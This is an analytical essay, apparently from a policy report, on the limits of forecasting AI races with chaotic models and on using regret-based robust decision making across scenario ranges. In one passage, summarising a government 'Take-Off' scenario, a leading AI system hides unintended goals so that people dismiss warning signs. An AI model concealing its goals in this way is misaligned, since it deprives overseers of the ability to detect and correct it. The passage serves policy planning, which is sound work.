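How accurate the model must be also depends on how far ahead it has to forecast. For a fixed date, a model that is close enough to correct gives nearly correct probabilities. Frigg and colleagues reject the stronger claim that a nearly correct model does so at all times. At r = 4, errors double about once per cycle, so an analyst whose equation is off by a steady 0.0004 per cycle can forecast eight cycles ahead to within about 0.1. For the same precision, each further cycle requires an equation about twice as accurate.

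In the long run, the apprentices' forecasts for the pond also become similar again. By weeks 16 and 32, both have spread over the whole range. The long-run share of weeks above 0.9 is 20.5 per cent with the Freshman's equation and about 20.3 per cent with the true one. Frigg and colleagues accept this for their example but warn against relying on it elsewhere. The example map shows why, since lowering r by about 4 per cent, from 4 to 3.83, raises the share above 0.9 to a third. Frigg and colleagues add that many real systems, including the climate, never settle into a fixed long-run pattern.

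Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that the criticisms from Winsberg and his co-authors all fail. They restate the claim to say that if a model is structurally unstable, errors in its structure limit in principle how well it can produce probabilities fit for decisions. The critics can accept much of this and still ask how often the limit matters.

Lam takes a middle position and thinks the two sides are closer than they sound, since both accept that errors in a model's structure can be a worry in some cases. Lam asks that a forecast be "sufficiently" stable for its purpose, not that it come with a proof of structural stability, which would disqualify most climate models. The modeller therefore has to show that the particular result does not come from a fragile feature of the equations. Whether the result does depends on which alternative equations count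 as close. In the example map at r = 4, changes that keep the peak at exactly 1, like the one in the pond, can preserve the kind of behaviour. If the peak may drop even slightly, some nearby maps have stable cycles instead of chaos.

### What this means for race models

Climate modellers work from known physics and can check their results against a long record of observations. Race modellers have neither, so their equations are surely further from the truth than the Freshman's. Nobody knows how much further, because there is no record from which to calculate a race model's error per step. If the error were 0.1 instead of 0.005, a forecast at r = 4 would last about two cycles.

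If Frigg and colleagues are right, therefore, a probability from a chaotic race model, such as "a 3 per cent chance of crossing the line in 2029", should not be treated as betting odds. The casino went bankrupt by relying on probabilities of this kind. The model may still help to explain how delay or gradual adjustment works, and they agree that imperfect models can be useful in this way.

Even if Winsberg's side is right that a general argument against nonlinear models fails, that doesn't make any particular model reliable. The defence of climate models rests on features of those models, and race modellers would have to show that their own models have comparable features.

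Lam's test is the most practical of the three because an analyst can apply it to one result at a time. The share of cycles above 0.9 fails the test, since it went from 0 to 100 per cent when the equation changed. The ceiling does much better, since at r = 3.7 a race that starts below 0.925 stays below it with full adjustment, gradual adjustment, two developers and the pond's correction. A forecaster can report that limit with some confidence, although an untried equation might still break it.

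### Weather forecasts

Meteorologists have the longest experience with ensembles of a chaotic system. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, describes how they typically run about 50 forecasts from almost identical starting conditions. If the runs stay close together, the atmosphere is in a predictable state, and if they spread out quickly, it is not. Day-to-day weather can be forecast around two weeks ahead on average, but the spread shows when a particular forecast will last longer or fail sooner. Race forecasters could use the spread in the same way. In the first ensemble above, the runs for cycle 3 are closer together than those for any other cycle in the table, although all of them come from the same starting error.

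Weather models also have a well-understood structural error. The best global models divide the atmosphere into boxes about 10 km wide and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Palmer explains why shrinking the boxes brings diminishing returns. Suppose that a model gives good forecasts for seven days, and that errors at each newly visible scale grow twice as fast as errors at the next larger scale. Halving the box width then adds three and a half days, halving it again adds less than two, and no number of halvings extends good forecasts beyond 14 days.

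Since 1999 forecasters have added random terms for what happens inside the grid boxes, and most weather models now include them. This is a simple form of the ensemble procedure's third step. It works because forecasters can use observations to set the size of the random terms, which a race modeller would have to guess.

The probabilities have proved good enough to act on. Relief agencies used to wait for a disaster before they sent food, medicine and shelter. Now some set a threshold in advance and send supplies as soon as the ensemble's forecast probability exceeds it. They can choose a sensible threshold because forecasters issue forecasts so often that anyone can check how frequently events given a 30 per cent chance have happened.

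AI systems now forecast the weather about as well as the older physics-based models, but they may be less suitable for estimating uncertainty. Palmer reports a test in which two researchers cut the starting error by a factor of 1,000. The tiny errors grew rapidly in the physics-based models, as they should, but hardly grew in the AI system, because it had learned from data in which the small-scale errors were already as large as they could get. A model can therefore make good single forecasts and still produce ensembles that are too narrow.

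### Conflict forecasts

Armed conflict is more like an AI race than the weather is, because the people involved respond to each other, and it provides many cases for scoring forecasts. In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) forecast deaths from organised violence one month ahead in about 50 countries from 2018 to 2024, or about 4,200 forecasts in total. They used one machine-learning method and varied the information they gave it. Some of this information was structural, such as national income, population, type of government and ethnic divisions.

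| Information used | Average error (log of deaths) | Compared with recent deaths only |
|---|---|---|
| Recent deaths only | 0.572 | |
| Recent deaths and structural information | 0.571 | 0.2% lower |
| Structural information only | 0.742 | 30% higher |

Adding structural information to data on recent deaths improved the forecasts too little to distinguish from chance, and the percentage error rose slightly. The results were similar three and six months ahead. The version without recent monthly deaths still included the previous year's total, which was its most useful input, so structural information alone would probably have done worse.

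Some forecasting systems also use news reports, satellite images and other live data. ViEWS, one of the best known, is among those that forecast better than older models built on structural causes. But Chadefaux and Schincariol argue that many such systems get much of their predictive power from data on recent violence, whatever else they include. A new source of data is worth including only if it improves on forecasts made from recent violence alone.

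Their explanation is that violence leads to more violence. An attack prompts retaliation, armed groups need time to regroup, and fighting comes in bursts of two to five months that fade gradually. National income and forms of government change too slowly to show when the next burst will come.

In conflicts, the most recent value is the best single guide to the next one, unlike in the example map at r = 4. There, forecasting that the next cycle will be like the present one gives an average error of 0.41, while always forecasting 0.5 gives an average error of only 0.32. The pattern in conflicts is evidence against wild swings from one month to the next, but not against chaos in general, since weather is chaotic and today's weather is still a decent guide to tomorrow's.

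These forecasts fail to predict new outbreaks, because the recent record of a country at peace contains nothing from which to predict a war. Chadefaux and Schincariol included only countries with at least 50 months of deadly violence, so their scores do not cover first outbreaks in peaceful countries, which they name as the method's weakest point. Structural information has not predicted these outbreaks well either. Chadefaux and Schincariol suggest combining the two, using recent events to forecast the short term and structural causes to forecast slow changes in risk.

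The first crossing of a danger line in an AI race would resemble the outbreak of a new war more than the next month of an existing one. A forecaster can use the recent record to estimate whether developers will spend more next quarter. But that record contains no example of, say, one state attacking another's data centres to stop it from getting ahead, so the method that works best for forecasting conflict is of little use here.

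### Why AI escalation is hard to score

Fifty countries provide 600 scored forecasts a year, while one AI race with two release cycles a year provides only two. An analyst who only counts dangerous cycles would need about 70 independent cycles, or 35 years, to tell by the usual statistical standards whether their true share is 20.5 per cent or a third. The settings would also have to stay the same throughout.

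Many of the most important events can also happen only once. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance that rivals will abandon safety testing this year, and they do not, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. With many such forecasts, we could check whether one in ten of the predicted events happened, but we have no such set of forecasts for the first event of its kind.

It is also unclear what would count as escalation. Race intensity has no agreed measure, and two observers might agree that a company released a model early but disagree about whether a rival was the reason. Without a rule for such cases set in advance, a forecaster can usually claim afterwards to have been right.

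Published forecasts can also change the outcome. Chadefaux and Schincariol describe how governments may use force to pre-empt unrest that a model predicts, while rebels move to places where it predicts none. A warning about an AI race could lead governments to negotiate, and the forecast would then look wrong because they acted on it. It could also lead them to race harder. In either case, the forecast's score doesn't show how good it was when the forecaster made it.

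Analysts can build up a track record faster on smaller questions, such as whether a developer brings forward its next release within a month of a rival's launch, whether it shortens its published safety tests, or whether a government tightens its chip export rules after a foreign AI model sets a record. Several companies and governments face such choices every few months, and outsiders can observe what they decide. An analyst could compare a race model's predictions with those of a simple rule that each actor will do what it did last time. If the model does no better than the rule, its ensembles deserve no extra weight in forecasts of escalation. If it does better, that is only indirect evidence that it can forecast escalation, since a model could predict release dates well and still be wrong about a crisis.

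## Use scenario ranges to choose between policies

If the reaction strength (r) of the example map could be anything from 3.5 to 4, a forecaster cannot tell a minister how often the race will be above 0.9. The minister may be able to choose a policy without knowing this. Suppose the rivals could agree on measures that cut the reaction strength by a tenth. It would then be at most 3.6, so the ceiling (r/4) would be at most 0.9. The minister would only have to decide whether keeping the race from going above 0.9 justifies the measures.

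Choosing between policies can take less information than forecasting a race. When nobody trusts the predicted path or the probabilities, an analyst can list the regimes the race might be in, score each policy in each one, and look for a policy that performs acceptably in all of them.

### A table of policies and regimes

The next table compares two policies this way, using invented losses in arbitrary units, so lower is better. In a calm race the intensity settles, in a cycling race it rises and falls within bounds, and in a runaway race it keeps growing. The example map cannot produce a runaway race. A chaotic race counts as cycling here because the damage comes from the peaks, whether or not the pattern repeats.

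| Policy | Calm | Cycling | Runaway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the race | 2 | 4 | 20 | 13 |
| Agreed limit | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

A policy's regret is the difference between its loss and the smallest loss of any listed policy in the same regime. In a runaway race, the loss is 20 without the limit and 7 with it, so the regret of having no limit is 13. The limit's largest regret is 3, in a calm race, where the loss is 5 with the limit and 2 without it. A decision maker who wants to minimize the largest regret therefore chooses the limit, although it is the worse policy in two of the three regimes.

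One rough probability is enough to check this choice. If calm and cycling races are equally likely, and p is the chance of a runaway race, then:

expected loss without a limit = 3 (1 − p) + 20p

expected loss with the limit = 5 (1 − p) + 7p

The two policies have the same expected loss when p is 2/15, or about 13 per cent, and the limit has the lower expected loss above that. People who put the chance of a runaway race at 20 per cent and at 60 per cent should therefore both choose the limit. The split between calm and cycling races matters only a little. The threshold would be 19 per cent if all the other races were calm and 7 per cent if they all cycled.

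The limit's loss can matter more. The next table raises it in both calm and cycling races and keeps the other numbers the same.

| Limit's loss in calm and cycling races | Its largest regret | Choice by largest regret | Chance of a runaway race above which the limit has the lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Limit | 13% |
| 10 | 8 | Limit | 35% |
| 15 | 13 | Tie | 48% |
| 20 | 18 | No limit | 57% |

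With a loss of 20, comparing the policies by their largest regret reverses the choice, and the limit has the lower expected loss only if a runaway race is more likely than not.

A simpler rule is to choose the policy with the smallest worst loss. If the loss with the limit is 18 in calm and cycling races, this rule still selects the limit, because a runaway race without it brings a loss of 20. But the limit would then make the loss 16 larger than necessary in a calm race, to make it 13 smaller in a runaway one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in the economics of climate change, describes decisions made this way as often too conservative.

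In these calculations, the choice between the two policies depends on their costs and on whether the probability of a runaway race is above a threshold, not on the path of the race. The costs and the probability are hard to estimate, but errors in them do not double with every release cycle.

### Robust decision making

The most developed method for this kind of comparison began at RAND, an American research organisation, in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall working separately on climate change and on the move of eastern European communist countries to market economies. Forecasts were a poor basis for policy in both cases.

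Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out this method, which they call robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They designed it for "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities, or the value of different outcomes. All three are in dispute for AI races. Two governments that agreed on the equations might still disagree about whether an accident is worse than falling behind.

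In their method, a computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one guess about how the world works with one policy. It calculates the regret in each scenario, then searches for the futures in which a promising policy does worst. People examine those failures, change the policy or add a new one, and run the search again. A policy is robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of futures, judged by the values of each party to the decision.

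This is related to the statistician Leonard Savage's rule of minimising the largest regret, but Lempert and colleagues list several faults in that rule. For example, it can give too much weight to a very unlikely disaster, and participants can manipulate the result by lying about how seriously they take each future. Lempert and colleagues also give a relative version, which divides regret by the best result available in the same future. For the losses in the first table, relative regret is 1.86 for no limit and 1.5 for the limit, so the limit is still better, but by a much smaller margin than 13 to 3.

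Analysts can introduce probabilities late, once they have narrowed the problem down to a few uncertainties. Lempert and colleagues then ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. In the invented table, the conclusion changes at the 13 per cent threshold.

Robust policies often adapt to events. In the book's main example, on sustainable development, no fixed strategy was robust, and the search led to a "safety valve" strategy. In a race, the equivalent might be a limit that the rivals negotiate now but apply only if a warning sign appears. Suppose this policy's loss is 3 in a calm race, 5 in a cycling race (because of some false alarms) and 9 in a runaway race. Its largest regret is then 2, less than for either fixed policy. It also has the lowest expected loss of the three if the chance of a runaway race is between 8 and 33 per cent.

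That advantage disappears if the warning comes too late. Once the loss in a runaway race exceeds 10, the permanent limit has the smaller maximum regret. The analyst therefore needs to know how quickly the rivals could detect a runaway race and respond, but does not need to predict the race's exact path.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, a climate study from July 2026, shows how to apply regret when the equations themselves are in doubt. It assembles 100 model structures from published research, uses them to derive candidate policies, and tests each policy across a range of futures. It averages over uncertain settings within a model but assigns no probabilities to the structures, then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. As the title indicates, the result favours faster emissions cuts. Race modellers could do the same, treating steps,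 delays and gradual adjustment as the alternative structures.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies robust decision making to AI developers' safety policies. Mengesha argues that policies built on contested forecasts tend to fail, either because the parties cannot agree on the assumptions and do nothing, or because they agree on a plan that breaks when events turn out differently. AI companies already have internal triggers, such as test results that require stronger safeguards before release, but they know little about what other companies and governments would do in a crisis.

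Mengesha proposes a public register of planned responses to scenarios. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met. The paper describes this procedure but does not score particular policies. Mengesha expects resistance, since companies gain bargaining power by keeping their intentions vague.

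Some conditional plans could make a race worse. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. In a race model, such a rule raises the reaction strength, because one company's risk-taking permits another's. Filing the plan would at least let others see the danger before the condition was met.

A second RAND proposal is also meant to do well in any future. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and keeping its later options open. Their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

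### Published scenarios of AI competition

An analyst who wants more than three invented regimes can start from a published set. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five scenarios for British policymakers, including an arms race called "Take-Off". In that scenario, AI surpasses human experts at almost all mental tasks from 2029. The United States controls the leading systems, China is close behind, and both neglect safety. The leading system has goals that its developers did not intend, and it hides them well enough that people dismiss the warning signs.

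The scenarios originated in work with more than 70 experts in 2023. They picked five uncertainties, including capability, safety and geopolitics, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing those that made no sense left 13, and experts chose the five they considered most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote all the scenarios, added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every scale.

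The office left any response by the British government out of the scenarios so that departments could test their own policies. It also did not estimate how likely each scenario was. It warns that shortages of computing power, data or energy may matter more than the scenarios suggest, and that greater capability may not lead to wider use.

The choice of combinations also limits the scenarios' use for questions about racing. The set contains five of the 15,625 combinations that six five-point scales allow. The only scenario with the highest score for capability also has the lowest scores for cooperation and security, so a policymaker cannot use it to separate the effects of very fast progress from those of a hostile race, or to test how a policy would work if progress were rapid and cooperation were good. The scenarios also focus on outcomes by 2030, so a policymaker could not easily use them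 to distinguish a race that repeatedly intensifies and eases from a steady one.

Users can narrow the range further. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high capability and tested its plans against only three of the five scenarios. That makes sense for exploring the pressures advanced AI would put on hospitals, but those scenarios cannot show whether the department would spend too much if progress slowed. Similarly, leaving the calm race out of the invented table would reduce the limit's largest regret from 3 to 1.

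RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents scenarios about who gains power. The scenarios combine two ways of developing AGI, centralised and decentralised, with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or its development halts. The team reviewed existing research, drafted the scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

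Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, and assumed throughout that AGI is possible and transformative. The set therefore excludes a slowdown like the British "Slow Burn" scenario, in which AI causes less disruption than expected. They also caution that their interviewees, mainly AI experts, may have focused too much on technology and too little on other influences.

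For *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) built five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, by consulting experts and systematically combining uncertainties. In the Centre's web version, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, each scenario has two endings, which helps readers see where a decision could still change the outcome.

Written scenarios cannot show how officials would behave. To find out, a RAND team turned nine AGI crises into two-hour exercises. Girven reports 52 sessions totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. The exercises can show that a plan takes too long to agree on or that nobody has the authority to carry it out. But the players know it is a game, and the team says it aims to improve preparedness rather than to predict what would happen.

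### Where scenario ranges can mislead

People may disagree about the scores even when they agree on the regimes. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a disagreement about whether speed makes a race to AGI more dangerous. Kreps sees the main danger in a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and states cut corners on safety.

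If Kreps is right, the limit might prolong the most dangerous period. If this raises the loss under the limit in a runaway race from 7 to 18, the largest regrets become 2 without the limit and 3 with it. The choice then reverses, and the probability threshold rises from 13 to 50 per cent. A single table would hide this dispute, so the analyst should make one for each view and look for a policy that does well in both. Verifying what rivals are doing is a good candidate, since it would reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps and help enforce the safety standards Brundage wants.

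The range may also leave out what actually happens. The forum post *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai* describes existing AI scenarios as "much more illustrative than comprehensive". Scenarios also become outdated quickly. In the "Plateau" scenario from July 2025, models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026 and a shortage of data limits progress. But the Government Office for Science reports that by February 2026 leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours with a 50 per cent success rate, up from 4 minutes in March 2024. The office also had to revise its own scenarios. It replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" because AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, and cut the safety score of its arms race scenario from 4 to 1.

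Omitting a regime can reverse a decision. The invented table, for example, leaves out a rival that secretly breaks the agreement. If the loss in that case is 30 with the limit but only 12 without it, the limit's largest regret becomes 18, and having no limit becomes the better choice. Lempert and colleagues recommend searching for futures in which the preferred policy fails, and including doubtful ones at first, because leaving out an important future does more harm than including an impossible one. Here the search would lead the negotiators to add inspections or a right to withdraw before they signed. No search can guarantee a complete list, but a policy can still work in a future that the list doesn't describe exactly. For example, a plan for secret breaches may work whichever rival cheats.

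Including doubtful futures creates the opposite problem, because a wide enough range can justify almost any policy. If a supporter of the limit adds a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 without the limit and 7 with it, the largest regret of having no limit rises to 993. An opponent can add an equally extreme future in which the limit lets a hostile state win. Choosing the policy with the smallest largest regret then favors whichever side assumed the bigger loss.

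Lempert and colleagues restrict the range to futures that no available information refutes. A great many futures pass that test, and deciding which are plausible is itself a rough judgement of probability. It helps to make that judgement explicit. If we consider only the first catastrophe in the table, the limit has the lower expected loss when the chance of that catastrophe is above 0.2 per cent. The two sides can then argue about whether the evidence supports even that small a chance. For some catastrophes nobody will be able to tell, and the table will not resolve the disagreement.

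Readers may also mistake a vivid scenario for a forecast. A detailed story such as *AI 2027* can seem more likely than a vague one, although added details can only make it less likely. If a story needs five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, the whole story has a 33 per cent chance. Leaving out likelihoods does not prevent the mistake, because readers can infer them from the number of scenarios. The experts chose the five British scenarios to be diverse, so their number is not evidence of how likely each one is. One of the five is an arms race, and a reader who took that to mean a 20 per cent chance would be above the 13 per cent threshold in the invented table.

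Finally, regret depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a crash programme to win the race, which gains 10 in a calm race, loses 4 in a cycling race and loses 40 in a runaway race. Its largest regret is 33, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But its gain in a calm race raises the limit's largest regret from 3 to 15, while the largest regret of having no limit stays at 13. Adding the crash programme therefore changes the decision maker's choice from the limit to no limit.

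The analyst can guard against this by removing policies that no government could or would carry out, then checking whether the choice changes when any other policy is left out. The analyst can also compare expected losses, because comparing two policies this way does not involve a third. The limit has a lower expected loss than no limit once the chance of a runaway race exceeds 13 per cent, whether or not the crash programme is on the list.
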